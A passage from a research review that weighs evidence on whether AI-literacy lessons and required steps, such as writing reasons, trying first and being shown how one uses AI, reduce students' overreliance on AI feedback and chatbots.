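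Seven students completed a survey before and after the lessons. Their confidence in working with AI while keeping their own voice rose from 23 to 31 out of 35, and their awareness of ethical problems rose from 16 to 18 out of 20. Their belief that AI helps students succeed also rose, from 30 to 35 out of 40, which might lead them to use it more. With only seven students and no control group, these figures are weak evidence of what the lessons achieved.

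The instructor who taught the rest of the seminar had not attended the four lessons. Near the end of the semester, he told the researchers that he had "not noticed a shift per se". For one assignment students had to interview someone, and most of them appeared to have used AI to invent the quotes. He noticed because the quotes didn't sound like the people they were attributed to, such as a nurse.

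This is one teacher's impression of one class, and he also found the students disengaged from the course. He could not compare them with a class that had no AI lessons, where the problem might have been worse. Inventing interviews is answer offloading and cheating, so it is weak evidence of how the same students would treat comments on a draft. But few of the other researchers looked at students' later coursework.

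Kolahdouzipour and Kulavuz-Onal explain the gap as a failure of transfer, in which students did not recognise that what they had learned applied to a new assignment. That may be true of subtler skills, such as adding their own voice to a text. But students who had just debated the ethics of AI probably knew that they shouldn't invent an interview, and did so to save time. If so, an assignment that is harder to fake, such as one that requires a recording of the interview, would do more good than another lesson on the ethics of AI.

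### Lessons on using feedback

Of these studies, *Fostering feedback literacy by scaffolding self-regulated feedback* gives the closest view of trained students receiving AI feedback on their own writing. The 56 Chinese students in the ChatGPT class had 25 minutes of training, then three sessions of about 45 minutes each in which they discussed and revised their essays with ChatGPT. It already had the topic and the marking rubric, and the students had a list of useful prompts, such as one asking which part of their writing was weakest according to the rubric.

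In interviews with nine of these students, several described the kind of checking that AI literacy lessons are meant to encourage. One checked ChatGPT's advice on prepositions and verb forms online. Another challenged a grammar correction that seemed wrong, and ChatGPT retracted it. A chatbot may also retract a correct answer when a student challenges it, so this isn't a reliable way to check. A third student left out words beyond her vocabulary because she wanted to write at her own level.

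Others had trouble judging the feedback. One student said her English was not good enough to evaluate some of it. She kept getting feedback from ChatGPT that her essay lacked fluency, but she didn't understand what was wrong with it, even after ChatGPT generated a sample essay for her. Knowing more about AI would hardly have solved that problem.

One student described relying too much on good feedback from ChatGPT. She sometimes realised that she could have written the better expressions it suggested herself, but with ChatGPT available, she said, "I just let it do the thinking for me." She worried that her skills would get worse and tried to practise without it from time to time.

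The interviews can't show whether the training caused any of this behaviour. The other class was also trained, in its case to review classmates' work, so the study compares two sources of feedback and has no untrained group. The ChatGPT class's slightly higher feedback literacy therefore isn't evidence that instruction works. The researchers also did not test how often students accepted flawed feedback, and the students they interviewed may have best remembered the times they were careful.

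### Does longer or more practical teaching work better?

The table compares how long each study taught its students, how much they practised with AI, and what the researchers measured.

| Study | Teaching | Practice with AI | Evidence on reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | 3.4 minutes of extra reading | None | Decisions on correct and wrong answers |
| Clerc and colleagues | 2 hours | Testing and improving prompts, judging answers | Prompts accepted, answers judged, follow-up questions |
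| Bravo-Duarte and colleagues | 5 hours over three months | Looking for ChatGPT's mistakes | Two questions about trust and checking |
| Kolahdouzipour and Kulavuz-Onal | 5 hours over two weeks | Writing prompts, rewriting AI text | Self-ratings, one instructor's impression |
| *Fostering feedback literacy by scaffolding self-regulated feedback* | 25 minutes | Three sessions of feedback on students' own essays | Self-ratings, interviews |
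| Alshehri and colleagues | 11 weeks | Drafting and revising assignments, with logs | Self-ratings, written reflections |

The larger benefits found after longer teaching could come from the teaching itself or from less strict measures of reliance. The strictest test followed the shortest lesson, a few minutes of reading, while the longest course relied on students' descriptions of themselves. Students who have spent 11 weeks learning to verify AI output know that they are supposed to verify it, and will probably say that they do. The five-hour course in Spain also doesn't fit a simple link between teaching time and benefit, since it had almost no effect even on what students said.

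The case for practice is a little stronger than the case for reading alone. In France, students practised a routine of predicting, testing, judging and asking again, and two days later they used parts of it on new problems. In Estonia, students only read about mistakes. Practice could help because it gives students who doubt an answer something to do besides reject it. But the French students were about four years younger, had over 30 times as much instruction, and mostly made different kinds of decisions. No study has compared the two kinds of lesson using similar students and the same test.

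How closely the test resembles the lesson may matter as much as practice. The workshop students learned to question prompts, then did the same in the test on new science topics. In the American seminar, students practised rewriting AI paragraphs but later had to interview someone, which required a different kind of restraint. A lesson on checking prompts may not help students much with AI comments on their essays, where the AI determines what to criticise and the student may never write a detailed prompt.

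### Feedback on students' own work, and tests without AI

The Estonian students judged finished solutions to puzzles they had not yet tried, and the French students used a chatbot to answer science problems. Both studies recorded individual decisions, but neither gave students AI feedback on their own work. Students reviewing feedback on their own drafts know what they meant to say, so they may notice when a comment misreads them, but they may also not know what is wrong with a text they have just finished. Tao and colleagues did record students' decisions on flawed suggestions for their own drafts, but they tested a step students had to complete while deciding, rather than a lesson beforehand.

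There is also very little evidence on whether AI literacy lessons help students work without AI afterwards. The only result that might count is the timed essay in Saudi Arabia, if students wrote it without AI. Even then, it would show that 11 weeks of structured writing practice improved students' writing, but not how much the lessons about AI contributed.

Precise prompts and good follow-up questions may raise students' marks only while they have the chatbot. The AI tutor's hints had this effect in the Turkish maths experiment. Testing the French students in science without the chatbot would show whether the same happened there.

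The lessons also taught students little about when to do the work themselves. Clerc and colleagues explicitly excluded deciding when not to use AI from their workshop. Looking for invented references, as students did in Spain, prepares them only for wrong output. The Saudi course came closer by covering how to manage reliance on AI. One student wrote in a reflection, "Next time I'll write the first draft without AI". The researchers collected these reflections in the last week of the course, so they couldn't see whether students kept to such plans.

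## Do prompts and required steps during use reduce overreliance?

A lesson about AI helps only if students remember it when they use AI, perhaps weeks later and close to a deadline. Teachers or designers can instead require a check during use, such as having students give a reason before they accept any suggestion. In one experiment, this requirement helped students reject flawed AI suggestions without rejecting more of the sound ones. That was a clearer gain in judgement than the AI literacy lessons in Estonia or France produced. Other steps have had weaker or mixed results, and there is no good evidence that students keep checking suggestions once they no longer have to.

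### An idea from medicine

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed this idea from medicine for their research on AI advice. Many wrong diagnoses come from hasty reasoning rather than missing knowledge, so hospitals and medical schools have tried teaching doctors about common reasoning errors. They have also tried cognitive forcing functions, which are steps such as a checklist or a pause that interrupt a quick judgement as the doctor makes it. Studies that Buçinca and colleagues cite suggest that forcing functions improve diagnosis more than teaching does. Schools face much the same choice with AI, but a pause lets trained doctors use what they know, and students may not yet have the knowledge they need.

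In their experiment, 199 American adults looked at photographs of meals online. They had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI system gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

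When the AI's advice was wrong, people who saw it immediately chose the ingredient it suggested 64 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people who had one of the three steps. The first group found the right ingredient 8 per cent of the time and the second group 27 per cent. People who had no AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right, so the steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

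Across all questions, the share of people who found the right ingredient rose only from 56 to 57 per cent. Better decisions when the AI was wrong should have raised it by about 5 points, so people probably did slightly worse when the AI was right. Some of the benefit therefore seems to have come from people being more cautious overall.

People found the designs with a required step more complex but didn't like or trust them significantly less, despite Buçinca and colleagues' warning that people liked the most effective designs least. The researchers also warn that the steps may mainly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the advice was wrong, these people got the whole task right 11 per cent of the time with a step and 2 per cent without one, compared with 6 and 3 per cent for everyone else. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient to remove, which was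 the easier half of the task.

### Giving a reason for each decision

Tao and colleagues tested the effect of requiring students to justify their decisions about AI feedback on their own writing. Students in a data science course at an American university had 20 minutes to draft a proposal for testing a claim about teaching. Each then received eight AI suggestions, four sound and four flawed. The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and 64 to also write a brief reason for each decision. Everyone saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, but the instructors did not otherwise tell students to be critical.

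The last two rows of the table are calculated from the group averages.

| | Decision only | Decision and written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Right decisions, of 8 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| *d'* | 0.88 − 0.39 = 0.5 | 1.08 − (−0.23) = 1.3 |

These students accepted each of the four flawed suggestions less often and the sound ones slightly more often, though that increase could easily be chance. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's mistakes, by contrast, just became more cautious.

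It is less clear why this worked. Students who rejected at least one suggestion took a median of about five minutes over the eight decisions if they had to give reasons, and two minutes if they did not. The extra time alone may have helped. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that something was wrong, but Tao and colleagues argue that this should have made them doubt the sound suggestions too. They propose testing another group that spends the same time writing something unrelated to the decision.

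A third group had a button for accepting every suggestion at once, as in commercial assistants. These students were also supposed to be able to choose only some of the suggestions, but a configuration error limited them to one. The researchers therefore don't know how well this group would have separated sound suggestions from flawed ones. That comparison would have been the most useful one for teachers whose students use ordinary assistants.

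### Reasons without much thought

Ten of the 64 students who had to give reasons still accepted all eight suggestions. They typically wrote very short reasons, and some repeated the same reason across suggestions. Vague praise such as "worth adding" was the most common reason for accepting each flawed suggestion. Other students relied on a rule of thumb. For example, one accepted the invented theory because "extra evidence always nice".

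Some students rejected flawed suggestions without recognising what was wrong with them. A few wrote "Not really necessary" for all the flawed suggestions. Others turned down the invented theory because they believed that a proposal shouldn't mention arguments against its own hypothesis. They were right to reject it, but the same belief would lead them to reject good advice about counterarguments. The acceptance rates therefore overstate how many flaws students recognised.

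Requiring students to give a reason makes them use what they know, but it doesn't supply knowledge they lack. Tao and colleagues worry that students who already know the subject will gain most, widening the gap with their classmates. They couldn't check this because the activity was anonymous. They suggest more specific prompts about what to evaluate and what evidence to look for. A student who has to answer "Where did you find this source?" would at least have to search for the invented theory.

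The experiment also measured only whether students accepted wrong feedback. The researchers did not compare the quality of the revised proposals or ask students to write another one alone, so the results don't show how much, if anything, a student learned about proposals by giving eight good reasons.

### Showing learners how they use AI

Maier and colleagues studied the other problem, overreliance on correct help. Their participants were 704 British adults with an average age of 39, not students. They practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones without AI. During practice, most had an AI assistant that explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if asked.

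After each practice problem, some participants read a short AI-written comment about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next. For example, a participant might read that the assistant had done most of the working. The comments did not assess participants' mathematics, so they differ from AI feedback on a student's work. Other participants could earn points for effort. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they had asked for no more than guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

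| Practice condition | People | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Correct on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 146 | – | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 62% |
| AI and comments on its use | 144 | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points for effort | 138 | 15% | 58% |
| AI, comments and points | 139 | 10% | 64% |

The comments reduced the odds that a participant would ask for the full answer to a problem (odds ratio 0.47). For example, someone who would otherwise have asked on 40 per cent of the problems would ask on about 24 per cent. In the experiment, participants asked for the full answer on roughly 17 per cent of problems without the comments and 12 per cent with them.

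The comments also raised the odds of a correct answer on the unaided test (odds ratio 1.51). People who had read them solved about 66 per cent of the six problems, compared with 60 per cent among the other AI users, a gain of about a third of a problem.

Both results are borderline. The uncertainty intervals run from 0.22 to 1.00 for full answers and from 0.98 to 2.33 for the test, and the results are significant only in one-tailed tests, though Maier and colleagues had committed to those tests before collecting the data. People who read the comments did about as well as those who had practised without AI, so at best the comments kept AI from lowering scores. It is uncertain whether AI lowered scores at all, because people with AI alone did not score significantly lower than people without it.

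The comments seem to have worked by interrupting the habit of asking for full answers. About 38 per cent of the people who got only comments asked for a full answer at least once, almost the same share as with AI alone. But after someone had asked for one, the chance of asking again on the next problem was 56 per cent with comments and 70 per cent without. The comments did not make people better at predicting their own test scores, so they may not have improved people's understanding of their own skill. Perhaps people asked again less often because they felt watched.

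Points for effort had no detectable effect on requests for full answers or on test scores. People who could earn them asked for help of any kind on 23 per cent fewer problems than people with AI alone. The scheme may have discouraged them from seeking useful help too, even though they lost no points by asking for guidance. The points had no cash value, and a reward that counted towards a grade might work differently.

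A writing assistant could use the same idea. After a student accepts a sixth correction of the same comma error, it could point out the repeated error and offer her a sentence to correct on her own. Maier and colleagues suggest a similar message for students who keep asking an assistant to solve the same kind of integral, but they have not tested it.

### Trying first

Asking students to try a task before they see AI help is the simplest step, because a teacher can require it without special software. *Hint-Writing with Deferred AI Assistance* (Singh, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the autumn of 2023 with 97 graduate students in an online data science course. The students had to find the mistakes in somebody else's program and write a hint to help its author fix them. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, to look at a hint by GPT-4 whenever they liked, or to write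 their own hint first and revise it after seeing GPT-4's.

Students who tried writing hints themselves before getting AI help ended up with better hints than students who worked alone. About 45 per cent of the hints that students wrote alone missed every mistake in the program, compared with 25 per cent when AI help was available throughout and 12.5 per cent when students tried first. But the students who tried first could also copy from GPT-4, and they were not significantly better at finding mistakes than those who had AI help throughout.

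Trying first also didn't protect students from bad AI output. About 39 per cent of students made their hint worse in some way when they revised it, for example by giving away the solution. One student deleted a correct fix that GPT-4 had not mentioned. Another program rounded its results although the instructions said not to. Most students with AI help missed this trivial mistake when GPT-4 had missed it too.

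The test at the end of the course provides little evidence about learning. Students who had tried first averaged 5.7 out of 10, the same as those who had worked alone, and students with constant access averaged 4.8. The differences were not significant, but the analysis included only 55 students, 15 of whom had tried first, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. A confusing syllabus had led many students to think the test was optional.

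Thinking through a task before consulting AI may make students trust it less. For *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026) had undergraduates in a data visualisation course use an AI model in class for a semester, and 42 completed all the surveys. By the end, students who had to think through each task before consulting the AI gave it an average credibility score of 5.65, compared with 6.60 for students who could use it freely. Students who had to check its output against course materials gave it 6.22, which was not significantly different from either score.

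Islam and colleagues found lower trust, but this does not show better judgement, because they did not measure whether students checked more, accepted fewer errors or learned more. They had also deliberately chosen a small model that made frequent mistakes, so trusting it less was reasonable.

### Waiting, asking and being reminded

Walker and colleagues summarise several other trials of steps like those in the meal experiment. In a German study by Fischer and colleagues, university students who had to wait ten minutes for a chatbot did worse than students who could use it immediately. The session lasted 25 minutes, so the delay took away two-fifths of their time with a helpful tool. In a Spanish study by Rotter and colleagues, software controlled whether and when each student could use a chatbot during reading tasks. These students scored higher on a later test than students with unrestricted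 access, but not significantly higher than students who had no chatbot.

Making students ask for help seems to have little effect. Rai and colleagues gave 90 beginners in programming the same AI tutor, which offered hints to one group when a student seemed to be struggling and to the other only on request. The two groups made similar progress. Withholding the answer for longer can lower students' scores. Cao and colleagues compared an AI system that explained the right answer immediately with one that first gave encouragement, prompts and hints. Students who used the second system reported more independence and mental effort but scored lower afterwards.

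Prompts about how or why to study have not helped either. In *Enhancing School Students' Self-Regulated Learning through Generative AI Support*, Fütterer, Bardach and colleagues (2026) tested them with 241 German students in grades 7 to 9 who were studying physics or English with a chatbot. Some students got prompts about learning strategies, some got prompts about why the material was useful, and the rest used standard ChatGPT. According to Walker and colleagues, neither kind of prompt significantly improved students' use of strategies, interest, effort or knowledge, and students who got the strategy prompts rated relevance lower.

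A likely difference from the experiment by Tao and colleagues is that students can read a general reminder and carry on as before, whereas a required reason makes them write something about the particular suggestion before they can continue. But the two studies also differ in the students' ages, the tasks and the outcomes, and Fütterer and colleagues aimed to improve learning, not the detection of flaws.

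### When the step disappears

Students move between tools and courses, and most chatbots don't ask for reasons, so it matters whether the habit lasts without the required step. Tao and colleagues measured students' decisions only while the students had to justify them. Maier and colleagues tested people without AI immediately after practice and did not observe how they used an assistant later.

*Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of lasting habits. The participants were 58 paid volunteers in a graduate robotics course in Switzerland. For two lab sessions, 26 of them could use ChatGPT only through a form that required them to choose a goal (understanding something, writing code or fixing an error) and then fill in the details. The other 32 used ChatGPT freely. In the third session, everyone used it freely.

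Students wrote clear prompts aimed at understanding the code more often with the form, but this did not carry over to the third session. Most saw little point in the form and resisted changing their habits. The groups did not differ in task performance or learning. This is a weak test of whether the form's effect lasts, because the form may have had little effect to begin with. Even while it was in use, the groups did not differ significantly in any single feature of their prompts.

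Similarly, in the earlier study of peer reviews, students who lost their AI prompts wrote worse reviews than those who kept them. Singh and colleagues argue that habits from a specially designed interface may not transfer to commercial tools without such restrictions. They think that assigning students to critique and revise AI output is more likely to build a lasting habit, because students do it themselves instead of relying on the software to stop them. Their study didn't follow students into other courses, so this remains a guess. One student in the study by Islam and colleagues planned to think of ideas before consulting AI in future, but nobody checked whether the student did so after the term ended.

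### What the steps cost, and how students avoid them

Writing required reasons takes little time for eight suggestions, but the time adds up over a term. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, requiring reasons added about 22 seconds per suggestion for students who didn't accept everything. If the same rates held, the student in the earlier example, who sees 200 suggestions in a term, 10 of them flawed, would spend more than an hour writing reasons and accept two or three fewer flawed suggestions. That would be worthwhile if one of them was an invented reference in her dissertation, but hardly worthwhile if they only concerned commas. A teacher could ask for reasons only when a suggestion changes the content or adds a source.

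Tao and colleagues mention Australian teachers who ask for much more, requiring students to keep a log with 50 to 75 words on each decision about AI output. Eight suggestions would require 400 to 600 words, while the proposals in Tao and colleagues' own experiment averaged 359. Students who have to write more about the feedback than about the topic will probably start to repeat themselves.

Students' effort may fade over time. In the first week of the study by Singh and colleagues, students who had to try first spent a median of 28 minutes on the activity, compared with 11 or 12 minutes in the other groups. In the second week they spent 13 minutes, only slightly more than the other groups. They may have become quicker with practice, but the number who left their first attempt unchanged after seeing GPT-4's hint also rose, from one to four. Most students in every group were willing to do such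 activities again, though those who worked without AI were the most enthusiastic.

Students can also avoid the step. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) describes a programming tutor built to give hints, but some students still tried to get complete solutions from it. A student who fails can paste the problem into another chatbot. Maier and colleagues see this as a reason to leave full answers available and comment on how learners use them, since students then have less reason to go elsewhere. This is sensible, but the participants in their experiment were paid adults with no grade at stake, so they had little reason to look for a workaround.

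Students can also use a chatbot to write their reasons. This was less likely in the experiment by Tao and colleagues, where students worked in class with teaching assistants present and received no grade. If students wrote the reasons at home for a grade, some might think harder, while others might generate convincing answers with one more prompt. A teacher could instead ask a few students in the next class to explain a change they had accepted, which takes a couple of minutes and is much harder to do with a chatbot.
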